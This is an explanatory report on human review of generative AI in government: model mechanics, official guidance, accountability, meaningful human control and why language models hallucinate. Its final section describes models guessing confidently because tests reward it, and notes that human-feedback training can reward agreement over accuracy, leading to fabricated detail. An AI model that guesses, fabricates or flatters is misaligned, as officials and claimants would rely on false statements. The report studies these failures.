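# Human oversight of generative AI in government, and what AI systems know about their own limits

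## How governments use generative AI and what human oversight means

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or code in response to an instruction. In government it mostly means large language models, which power ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. Officials use them to write first drafts, shorten long files and answer questions. Human oversight means all the ways people check, correct, refuse or stop what such a system does. The most familiar is having an official read the text before anyone relies on it. Most official guidance calls for something like this, partly because a language model can write false sentences as smoothly as true ones and is said to be unable to tell them apart. That supposed inability is open to dispute, and so is the assumption that the official will notice the errors.

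### How a language model writes

A language model works with tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed list of them, usually tens or hundreds of thousands long. The model takes in the text so far (the instruction, any attached documents, whatever it has already written) and computes, for every token on the list, the probability that it comes next. The software then picks one token, either the likeliest or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the computation again. It stops when it picks a special token that marks the end of the reply. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product of many small steps:

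P(reply | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | prompt, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Suppose an official asks a model to summarise a housing file, and the model has written "The tenancy began in". If the file gives a start date in March, "March" might get a probability of 0.97. If the file gives no date, the probability may be spread thinly over several months and phrases such as "an unrecorded month", and the software may still pick a month such as "March". The official would see the same word in both cases. Each token the software picks becomes part of the input for everything after it, so the rest of the summary will tend to fit a March tenancy.

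The UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* (2025) describes this process more loosely as selecting the response most likely to fit the prompt. This is adequate shorthand, though an ordinary model does not compare complete responses and choose one.

The probabilities come from training, in which developers run the model over enormous amounts of text and, at each point, adjust its internal numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Further training rewards replies that people or other programs rate well, which is why a chatbot answers a question rather than continuing with another, equally plausible question. Many current models also write out some working before the final answer, using the same token-by-token process. This process does not itself check sentences against the world. Designers can add a limited check, for instance by connecting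 the model to a search engine. An output (whatever the system produces in one use) is usually called a hallucination when it presents as fact something that is false or that the source material does not support.

### Four kinds of government use

Ireland's Department of Public Expenditure told ministers in November 2026 that the country's public service uses AI unevenly, and mainly to draft, summarise and process documents (*AI should be catalyst to rethink how Government operates, Ministers told*, The Irish Times, 2026). Governments elsewhere also use AI to answer the public directly and to prepare material for decisions about individuals, and both uses matter for oversight.

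Drafting is the clearest case of human oversight. According to a UK government press release, staff at Companies House, the UK's register of companies, use Copilot to handle routine customer queries and draft responses. The person who sends a reply can check it against the query, which is usually short.

Summarising is harder to check because people read the summary instead of the file, and nothing in the summary shows what it left out. The US Department of Veterans Affairs lists "Summarization of Clinical Data" among its high-impact uses of AI, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). A missing allergy or a wrong dose in such a summary could harm a patient.

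The UK government answers questions from the public with a chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, which went live in its phone app on 14 May 2026. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) presents it as an alternative to searching 80,000 pages of guidance. The chatbot uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search finds official passages close in meaning to the question and a language model uses these passages to write an answer (Government Digital Service, *Developing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026). In two public pilots, more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions (Government Digital Service, *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026). The potential audience is much larger, since the app had 563,000 registered users according to Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026), though each of them has to opt in to the chatbot.

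The United States followed in September 2026 with America.gov, which runs at least partly on Google's Gemini. For now it sorts through public information. Engadget's *There's now an official US government AI chatbot* reports plans to let people apply for a passport or enrol in Medicare through it next year. A wrong output could then cause an error in someone's application or enrolment.

The example closest to a decision about an individual comes from the British asylum system. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) describes two tools. One searches asylum policy, and every caseworker who decides claims got it in July 2025. The other, in use since April 2026, summarises asylum interview transcripts for the civil servant who decides the claim, so a person still makes the decision but the model affects what that person reads. Some of its summaries failed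 the department's own checks. Illingworth's account is a blog post that relies on documents obtained by a campaign body, the Open Rights Group, and the Home Office has said publicly only that it uses a large language model.

Some AI tools used in such decisions are not generative. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a machine-learning model on claims for Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. The model picks out claims for staff to examine, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. An official can accept or reject each flag. A page of fluent generated text needs a different kind of checking, because any sentence in it could be wrong.

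### How much use there is

US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025 in the inventory they file with the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office. This is the most often quoted figure, but it is a poor measure of how much government text language models now write.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a "use" by its purpose, so a tool used by one analyst and a tool used by ten thousand people can each count as one entry. The total covers every kind of AI, including machine intelligence for small satellites, and every stage from planning to retirement. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) lists 1,818 uses as deployed or in pilot. The total excludes the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. The OMB guidance also lets agencies report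 the most ordinary uses collectively, including writing first drafts, summarizing long reports and writing computer code, so the count is least detailed for the everyday work of language models.

Published growth rates also differ. Government Executive reports an increase of 105%, from 1,757 uses in 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports 69%, which is consistent with the 2024 total of 2,133 in CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026). With either 2024 total, changes in reporting account for some of the growth. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, which its spokeswoman attributed to a change in reporting, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

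*Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that generative AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, about a quarter of all the AI uses those agencies reported. Eric Ueland, a senior budget official, said that more than three quarters of the large agencies reported giving at least 10,000 employees access to at least one major chatbot, according to FedScoop. Employees with access may not use the chatbots, but at that scale nobody could list each occasion when someone does.

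The UK Government's *Civil Service People Survey 2025* (2026) received 343,961 responses from 102 organisations, a response rate of 59%. Fieldwork ran from 23 September to 21 October 2025, according to the UK Government's *People survey results 2025* (2026). In the median organisation, 27% of staff said that AI tools saved them an hour or more a week. The share was 57% at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and 22% at both the tax authority and the Department for Work and Pensions. The 27% figure is the median of the organisations' scores, not the share of all civil servants. It also relies on people's own estimates and leaves out anyone who uses the tools but saves less than an hour a week. In the median organisation, 76% of staff thought AI was likely to change how they do their job within five years.

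In New Zealand's 2025 census of public servants, 33% of participants said they had ever used AI for work and 14% said they used it regularly, according to the New Zealand Public Service Commission. These figures don't measure how many outputs the AI produced, or what share of them a person read with any care before they went out.

### What human oversight covers

People use "oversight" for activities that happen at different times and catch different problems. In review before use, an official, the reviewer, checks an output before anyone relies on it. If the output cannot take effect without the reviewer's approval, there is a human in the loop. Only this arrangement can stop a specific error from reaching a specific person, but it takes staff time for every output.

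Supervision during operation is looser. Staff monitor a running service, look into outputs that users or automatic filters have flagged, and can correct the system or switch it off. They don't see every output, and by the time they see a bad answer somebody may have acted on it. Later still, auditors compare a sample of past outputs with the source files to work out how often the system made errors and how often reviewers let them through. An audit may come too late to help the people those outputs affected, but without one an office has little idea whether its reviewers are catching errors.

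The UK Government's playbook combines these forms of oversight according to how AI is used. It asks people to validate high-risk decisions that AI has influenced. Because nobody can review a chatbot's answers in real time, it asks instead for full testing before release, regular checks of the live tool, and a way for users to report problems that triggers a human review. So an answer from a government chatbot and a summary in an asylum file come under different forms of oversight, even if similar models wrote both.

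In the United States, the strictest safeguards apply to AI uses labelled "high-impact", a label agencies gave to 445 of the 3,611 uses. Once such a use is fully deployed, the Office of Management and Budget asks about testing, monitoring, operator training, a fail-safe and a route of appeal. The label applies only where the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action. Valerie Wirtschafter, the Brookings fellow who analysed the inventory, told FedScoop that she found this extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's policy, pointed out that such systems often inform a human, which makes the "principal basis" very hard to identify. The presence of a human decision maker can therefore become a reason to remove a use from the high-impact category. Brookings also found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some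 of the required information on risk measures, so outsiders cannot tell whether those measures exist.

### What a system might not know about itself

A common argument for human review is that the system does not understand its own limitations. The UK playbook makes a similar claim when it attributes hallucination to the lack of an "actual understanding of the content". The common argument combines several claims about model self-knowledge, meaning a model's ability to judge what it knows, predict how it will perform, or report how it reached an output. A model can have one of these abilities and lack another.

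One claim is that the model does not detect when it lacks a fact. If a user asks for the date of a claimant's last rent increase and the file does not contain it, a model that detects the gap would abstain, meaning it would decline to answer or say that the date is missing. Researchers can test for this ability by mixing questions whose answers they already have with questions that have no answer.

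Another claim is that a model can predict how well it will do a whole task, such as summarising a ninety-page file full of scanned letters, before it starts. A model might be good at spotting a missing date but very bad at this kind of prediction, since a summary can fail by leaving out something nobody asked about. Evaluators can test the claim by recording the model's prediction first and marking its work afterwards.

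Another claim is that the model cannot observe how it reached an output. If someone asks why the summary left out a doctor's letter, the model will usually give a reason. That reason is also generated text, and it may describe what happened in the computation or only what sounds sensible. Introspection, in the strict sense, is a report on internal states that is caused by those states rather than inferred from general knowledge. To test for it, researchers need a way to measure or change the internal states without relying on the model's report.

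People's self-knowledge is also uneven. A driver may know which parts of town are unfamiliar to her but have no idea how she recognises a face. Each kind of self-knowledge in a model would help a reviewer differently. A model that can identify which facts it lacks could mark a doubtful line, and one that can predict its own performance could send a difficult file to an experienced colleague. Accurate introspection would help explain an error after someone had found it.

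### An invented benefits office

An imaginary benefits office with invented numbers helps illustrate these points. A language model reads each claimant's file and writes a case summary, producing 10,000 summaries a month. Of these, 500 contain a material error, which is one that could change a decision or mislead the person who relies on the summary. Giving a claimant's savings as £16,500 when the file lists £6,500 is a material error, but misspelling a street name normally is not. The 5% error rate keeps the arithmetic simple and is not an estimate for any real office.

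Nobody in the office knows which 500 summaries contain material errors. A reviewer who reads twenty summaries will find one with a material error on average if they miss nothing, but if the errors fall at random, about 36% of such batches (0.95 to the power of 20) will contain none. If reviewers catch a share *c* of the errors, the number of residual errors is 500 × (1 − *c*). If *c* is 60%, 200 errors remain each month, and the 2% of summaries that contain them now have an official's approval. If reviewers caught every error in the summaries they read but had time for only half of them, picked at random, about 250 errors would remain. Reviewers can also introduce errors by "correcting" one of the 9,500 summaries that had no material error.

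## Why public bodies require a person to review what the system writes

Governments rarely set out their whole case for human review in one place. Pieced together from the guidance of several of them, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The outputs of a generative AI system can contain material errors.
2. The system cannot reliably say which outputs contain them.
3. When a public body acts, somebody must be able to give reasons for the act and answer for it.
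4. A human reviewer can find the errors.
5. So a person must review the outputs before the public body acts on them.

Whether outputs contain errors, whether the system can flag them and whether reviewers find them are empirical questions, so a good enough test could prove any of these claims wrong. The claim that somebody must give reasons and answer for a public act is legal and moral, so no test of a model could refute it. Error rates alone don't show that a person must review outputs. That conclusion also requires that the public body owes people reasonable care over accuracy and that no cheaper check works as well as a person. Guidance usually takes both for granted.

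The list combines an argument about accuracy with an argument about accountability, and they support different kinds of human involvement. Accuracy is a reason for someone to read the outputs, but only as long as the system makes errors and no other program finds them better than people do. Accountability would still be a reason to involve a person if the system made no errors, but it doesn't obviously require anyone to read each output, since a minister answers for thousands of letters she has never seen.

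### How governments state the case

The Government of British Columbia tells staff in *How to review generative AI outputs* that AI tools can produce convincing but false text because they predict words from patterns.

The New Zealand Government's *Accountability, responsibility and GenAI* is the bluntest about AI's self-knowledge, telling officials that generative AI cannot understand context or "know when something is wrong or harmful". As an absolute claim, this is false if a model can sometimes flag its own mistakes, but the case for human review requires only that a model cannot do so reliably.

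Other guidance seems to assume the opposite. The Ministry of Justice (2025), introducing a governance framework for its software engineers, says AI systems should default to human control when they meet conditions outside their scope. That requires some way to detect those conditions. The model would need no self-knowledge if ordinary software did this, for example with a rule that rejects any file over 200 pages, but a rule like that would not detect a missing rent date.

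How well a model can flag its errors affects how much people need to read. Suppose the model in the invented benefits office flagged 1,500 of its 10,000 monthly summaries as doubtful, including 450 of the 500 with material errors. Reviewers could read only the flagged summaries, but about 0.6% of the other 8,500 would be wrong. The office would have to decide whether 50 unread errors a month were acceptable.

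Under the UK Government playbook, the public organisation is always responsible for any output or AI-supported decision. The Scottish Government's *Principles for using AI* states, "People, not AI systems, remain responsible for decisions." British Columbia tells the individual employee, "You are the decision-maker". All three rule out blaming the software, but they leave room for disagreement about which person should answer for a mistake.

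The claim that reviewers can find the errors gets the least support. In a worked example from New Zealand, an official uses AI to summarise a long public document for a website. The official asks a colleague to review the summary, checks its accuracy and cultural appropriateness, looks for missing context, and can then publish it "confidently", though that confidence depends on how good the checks are. The UK playbook is more careful. It tells organisations to make sure that the people in the loop can identify risks and intervene, which treats competent review as something an organisation has to arrange. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) cites research by Ben Green suggesting that oversight policies often assume abilities people don't reliably have. Tom Crick is chief scientific adviser to the UK department that now includes the playbook's publisher, but he was writing in a personal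 capacity.

British Columbia also lists several different kinds of things AI cannot do. It cannot understand people's lived experiences, values or cultural context. It cannot fully understand an employee's role or workplace without clear direction, but a new colleague has the same limitation, and longer instructions may solve the problem. It cannot decide what information is appropriate, which could mean that it judges badly or that it has no authority to judge. It cannot guarantee that its outputs are original or correct, though no human drafter can either. The item closest to self-knowledge is that AI cannot understand why something is unclear or inappropriate. A reviewer would need to know which of these weaknesses to make up for, because spotting a wrong date takes different skills from spotting an insult.

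### The change in the UK's wording

The UK playbook of February 2025 told officials that AI systems "currently lack reasoning and contextual awareness". In 2026 the UK Government put a shorter version of the same ten principles on its AI website. The corresponding passage omits the statement about reasoning and says "AI outputs are not always accurate, you must verify them". The government may have cut the statement only to save space. Its *How-tos and resources* page describes the new material as complementing and updating the playbook, so the older text still stands.

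The unqualified claim that current models "lack reasoning" is hard to defend. Many of them work through a problem in writing before they answer, and they solve mathematics and programming problems that people solve by reasoning. The 2025 playbook acknowledges that some models "give the appearance of reasoning". If the claim means that nothing inside the model counts as reasoning, it is of little use to an official who needs to know whether a letter is wrong. People make mistakes even when they reason, and hardly anyone checks a pocket calculator's sums even though it doesn't reason.

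The argument about context is stronger. A model works only from its training and the material it receives. If a claimant phones to say that her husband has moved out and nobody adds a note to the file, the model's summary will leave it out. Designers can reduce this problem by connecting the model to more records. But a reviewer who sees only the same file will miss the same information, which is a reason to have the caseworker who took the call do the review, rather than whoever is free.

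The 2026 wording is easier to defend but explains less. Inaccuracy is a reason to check a system's output, but it doesn't show that a person must do the checking, since another program could compare every date in a summary with the file. The new version keeps the rule that humans must validate high-risk decisions but drops the older passage on chatbots.

This wording has consequences outside the civil service. The Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) assesses the Home Office's summary and policy-search tools against the playbook, including its principles on limitations and human control. It criticises the safeguards against inaccurate information entering the decision. A department would find it harder to dispute a count of its own faulty summaries than a claim about whether a model reasons.

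### If the machine were never wrong

Suppose the model in the benefits office wrote 10,000 summaries a month and drafted the decisions too, all without a material error. Proofreading would be a waste of time, but there would still be several reasons to involve people.

One reason is that official power usually belongs to a particular person. Under English law, officials can normally exercise a minister's powers on the minister's behalf. The Court of Appeal accepted this in the Carltona case of 1943, partly because the minister still had to answer to Parliament for what the officials did. That principle covers officials, and software isn't one. The 2025 playbook warns that legislation might not allow a public body to delegate a process to a machine, or might require a particular person to decide. Data protection law also limits wholly automated decisions. However accurate the software is,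 a sensible decision can still be unlawful if whoever made it lacked the power to do so. Delegation can also be partial. If an official reads only the software's summary before signing a refusal, the official has formally made the decision, but the software has selected the facts it was based on.

Public bodies also require review because they often have a duty to give reasons for their decisions. English law imposes no general duty to do so, but statutes and courts impose one in many settings. A claimant who loses £60 a week needs to know why, even if the decision is right, so that she can decide whether to appeal. *Humans in the Loop*, a study by three American law professors (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), argues that people can often give reasons where algorithms cannot, but that if the person doesn't understand the basis of the algorithm's recommendation, the explanation is little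 more than a rationalisation after the fact.

Automation might sometimes explain official decisions better than people do. In his lecture *Information Law and Automated Governance* (2023), UK Supreme Court justice Lord Sales suggested that a well-built system could leave an audit trail that helps citizens and reviewers understand how officials had used their power. His point applies better to software that follows written rules, where the record can show which rule was applied to which fact, than to a language model, whose stated reason is more generated text. An official who adopts a model's draft therefore needs her own reasons, based on the file and the law.

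People also challenge decisions in which every fact is right. A claimant may agree that she missed an appointment but insist that she had a good excuse. The playbook asks public bodies to tell people when they use AI and to give them a clear way to contest the result. Crick points out that the operator is not the only human who matters, since the person affected may not even know that AI played a part. The courts may not be much help, since the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, considers judicial review "not well-suited" to scrutinising automated decisions, according to Legal Futures' *Automated decision-making among new Law Commission projects*. A right to challenge requires somebody with the power to reconsider the case afterwards, but it doesn't by itself require somebody to approve every draft beforehand.

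Democratic accountability depends on a chain of people. A caseworker answers to a manager, the manager to a minister, and the minister to Parliament and eventually the voters. Nobody can question a language model in a select committee, vote it out or hold it liable in court. The Law Commission's July 2025 discussion paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Law*, links many of the legal problems with AI partly to its lack of legal personality, according to the New Law Journal. The commissioners raised the option of granting AI some form of legal personality but did not think AI was advanced enough yet. PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* reports that they were also concerned about harms for which "no natural or legal person is liable".

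Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron, whose work Crootof and colleagues summarise, describe a danger that develops more slowly. Legislatures give agencies power partly because of their expertise and flexibility, and an agency that automates its decisions may lose both. For example, if the staff of a benefits office had not assessed a claim for ten years, they could not tell the minister whether the rules were working.

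Some people think a machine's decision about a person offends that person's dignity, however accurate it is. In the strong form of this view, a human decision is more respectful simply because a human made it. Crootof and colleagues find a weaker form more acceptable, in which the official protects dignity by doing something useful, such as listening to the claimant or considering her circumstances. They also cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman, which found that people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved, though the source of the data mattered far more. Such perceptions are a poor basis for requiring review, because an official with no influence over a decision could still make it look more legitimate.

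### The jobs a reviewer might have

"A human in the loop" can therefore refer to very different jobs. Crootof and colleagues list nine and complain that policymakers rarely say which they mean.

| Role | What the person is there to do | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, adjust for circumstances, counter bias | Notices that savings of £16,500 should be £6,500 |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Returns the office to manual summaries |
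| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Explains a refusal to the claimant |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the person affected | Hears the claimant before deciding |
| Accountability | Answer for the outcome | Signs the decision and handles the complaint |
| Stand-in | Serve as proof that someone has done something about the risk | Ticks a box marked "reviewed" |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Holds every refusal overnight |
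| Warm body | Preserve a human job | Fills a post that software could replace |
| Interface | Link the system to its users | Helps a claimant with the online form |

One reviewer can do several of these jobs, some of them badly. She may slow the process down usefully but miss most of the errors. The office cannot tell whether adding her has helped unless it has said what she is supposed to do. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are currently stand-ins.

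They also describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after an old way of dividing work into what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Policymakers add a human to make up for an algorithm's weakness and expect to get the strengths of both. But adding the machine changes the human's work. A caseworker who used to read files now watches for rare errors in fluent summaries, and people are bad at staying alert for long periods.

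Their example from government is MIDAS, a non-generative system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to find fraud. It sent questionnaires to the people it accused, often to mailboxes that went unmonitored. If they didn't reply, it began taking money from their tax refunds and wages, with no human involvement. An audit later found that 93% of its accusations were wrong. Even among the cases with a human reviewer, 44% were wrong. The cases in the two groups may have differed, so the gap doesn't measure how much the reviewers helped. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

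### Control without a person at the last step

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give a philosophical account of meaningful human control with two necessary conditions, which they call tracking and tracing. They began with autonomous weapons but meant the account to apply more widely.

Tracking means that the whole decision-making system, people and software together, responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. To do that it must also respond to the facts. Here they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. If M is a method for finding out whether P is true, M tracks P when:

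- if P were true, M would indicate that P is true;
- if P were false, M would not indicate that P is true.

If P is "the tenancy began in March", a model that tends to write "March" whenever the file gives no date fails to track P, even if the tenancy happened to begin in March. The philosophers give the example of an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the background. It gave good results until it was given a picture of a husky in snow. They don't require perfection, so a probabilistic system can meet their standard if it is reliable enough for its purpose.

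The system must respond to reasons as well as track facts. If a claimant is about to lose her home, and the office regards that as a reason to hurry, the process should speed up. An accurate summary could still leave the eviction notice until the last page, where it is easy to miss.

Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. They must also be able to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail without anyone acting in bad faith. Programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will take responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same could happen in a benefits office if the supplier knows that the model skips handwritten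 letters but assumes that officials check for them, while the officials know that they are responsible but believe the summaries are complete.

On this account, control doesn't have to come from a person at the last step. A manager who understands the problem with handwriting and restricts the model to typed files may do more for control than a reviewer who approves every summary. This weakens the argument that somebody must read each summary because somebody must answer for it. Some reading is still needed, though. When the relevant reasons vary between claimants, it is hard to see how an office could respond to them if nobody looked at the case.

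Tracking and tracing are influential but not an agreed standard. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, a review of the health literature, found 17 records that mentioned tracing and 12 that mentioned tracking, but no consistent view of which conditions are essential. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* describes the concept of meaningful human control as still relatively vague and contested in law.

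### The reviewer who takes the blame

When the law or the public demands that a human be accountable, an organisation can comply simply by putting someone's name on the output. The reviewer may have three minutes for each summary, no access to the file and a manager who dislikes delays. If a summary turns out to be wrong, her approval protects the people who bought the system, set her targets and ignored earlier complaints, even though they had more control than she did. On this view, nominal review is worse than none, because it removes the pressure to fix the system.

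*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gave this problem its name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human with limited control absorbs the blame and protects the technology. The paper's main historical case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level that mattered, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident worse. Early headlines blamed human error, but the plant's managers had ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters, and the designers had left the operators without the reading they needed.

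Crootof and colleagues describe a harsher case, in which the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship in 2017 and ten sailors died. A confusing navigation system had let control of the steering pass between stations without the crew realising. The US Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to build a modified version of the system and install it on its destroyers over the next decade.

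Defenders of review can reply that these failures occur when control is only nominal, which their argument never called for. Crootof and colleagues think it may be legitimate to hold the human responsible when she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Crick wants reviewers to have real permission to disagree, and he quotes Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which rejected the idea that the "mere presence" of a human is enough. If the benefits office gives its reviewer the file, enough time and the authority to reject a summary, it is fair to ask her why she approved a bad one.

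Tracing can also place responsibility on a system's designers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a pilot should check, before taking over an aircraft, that its systems will let him do his duty, and that designers must make this check possible. If the pilot makes the check and the system still prevents him from doing his duty, responsibility may trace back to the designers. They insist that tracing is meant to put people in place who can prevent harm, as well as to find a culprit afterwards. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop (2025)* reaches a similar position from computer science. It finds that failures are often outside the human's control and recommends that lawmakers assign responsibility accordingly, without making scapegoats.

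This reply justifies review in principle, but it means review needs more resources, and an organisation can claim the benefit without providing them. UK guidance leaves some room for that. The 2025 playbook makes the public organisation responsible and asks it to name a senior owner for each AI project, but it also tells end users to assume responsibility for the outputs of the systems they use. A junior official could formally accept that responsibility while having no say over the model, the deadline or the number of cases. Where an office cannot give the official real control, the senior owner should answer for the errors and consider the playbook's advice for cases where the risk is too high, which is to reconsider using AI at all.

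## Why a language model can be wrong without any warning

A language model's false sentences are usually no clumsier than its true ones, which makes them harder for a reviewer to spot. This is because the model learns how to phrase a sentence from far more text than it has for most of the facts in it. For example, its training data may contain millions of sentences about when something began, but none about when a particular tenancy began.

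In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. All three answers followed the day-month format in the question, since a format is easier to learn than an obscure birthday.

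Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, is at Georgia Tech. In April 2026 *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version with a new experiment, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, leads it to produce false statements even when the text contains none. They say later training leaves many of these errors uncorrected, partly because the usual tests reward guessing.

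### Writing a valid answer and recognising one

The argument about pretraining starts with the simpler task of deciding whether a given text is valid. A model that reliably wrote valid answers would have to give them more probability than invalid ones, so anyone could use those probabilities to tell the two apart. If the training data provides no way to tell them apart, the model will therefore write errors.

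To make this exact, Kalai and colleagues turn a language model into a classifier:

1. Take all the plausible texts and divide them into a set of valid ones, V, and a set of errors, E.
2. Make up a test. Half the items come from the same source as the training text, which by assumption contains no errors. The other half are errors picked at random from E.
3. Look up the probability that the model gives each item. If it is higher than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, label the item valid. Otherwise label it an error.
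4. Work out the share of items with the wrong label. Call this err_iiv, for "is it valid".

For any language model, the probability that it writes an error, err, then satisfies:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all texts above the threshold in step 3 and how often the training source produces those texts. It is a weak measure of calibration because it tests the model's probabilities at only one threshold.

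Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date's probability is below that, so the rule labels every date an error, including the right one. The right date makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. Since δ is zero, the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

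Suppose the model always answers "I don't know" to this question, although the training source always gives a date. The model never states a falsehood, but δ is now 1, so the right-hand side falls just below zero and the formula no longer rules anything out. The result is therefore strong only for models with a small δ.

Pretraining tends to produce such models. It raises the probability a model gives to the training text, and if the model gave too much or too little total probability to the texts above the threshold, rescaling their probabilities would improve its score. A model flexible enough to make that adjustment should end up with a small δ. This doesn't depend on the network's design or on writing one word at a time. Real training text also contains errors, which should lead the model to make more of them.

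### Facts that appear once or never

A model can learn spelling from recurring patterns, but it can't work out a birthday it hasn't seen, because birthdays follow no pattern. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues show that the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala had proved an earlier version of this result, which didn't cover questions or "I don't know" answers, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*.

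Facts that appear only once in the training data matter because they help to estimate how many facts are missing from it. Alan Turing worked out that the share of a sample made up of items that appear only once estimates the chance that the next draw will be something new. For example, a beetle collector who has only one specimen of each of many species probably has many more species still to find.

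The rough bound leaves out some correction terms. With N training examples, the full bound subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, δ and, for birthdays, about half a percentage point. If δ is zero, a 20% share of one-off facts guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% with a million examples and about 19% with a billion.

Much official information is of this one-off kind. Kalai and colleagues mention obituaries and town meeting notes. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because every capital appears many times in the training data, but a council's exception to its own parking rules may appear in a single set of minutes. The facts of a claimant's case are normally not in the data at all.

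Rarity doesn't explain every error. References have been a prominent source of hallucinations, even though books and articles tend to be mentioned in several places, and invented references have turned up in official reports. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be worse than a database at storing titles. Models also repeat false statements from their training text.

### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

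Developers train a pretrained model further to make it useful and reduce its errors. This helps with some falsehoods, such as common misconceptions, though according to *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) the overall effect of training on human feedback is still debated. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points out, so their ratings can reward agreement rather than accuracy. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says that if the program that scores answers favours length and confidence, training will push the model towards detailed fabrications.

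Kalai and colleagues put most of the weight on tests. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A model with a probability p of being right expects p points from answering and none from abstaining, so it should guess however small p is. To discourage this, they propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and charging t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then pays when

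p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. To get the highest score, a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold. The table applies this to a rent date that the model has a 60% chance of getting right.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
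|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

(The 2025 preprint prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but the formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version.)

Few tests reward a model for saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards and found that nine gave essentially no credit for that answer. The tenth gave some, but possibly less than a fair-quality answer containing hallucinations would get.

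They also compared two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and left 2.6% unanswered. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and left 63.2% unanswered. o4-mini was more accurate but made more than three times as many errors. If each correct answer earned a point and each error lost one, o4-mini would score −56.2 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini −4.8, while a model that answered nothing would score zero.

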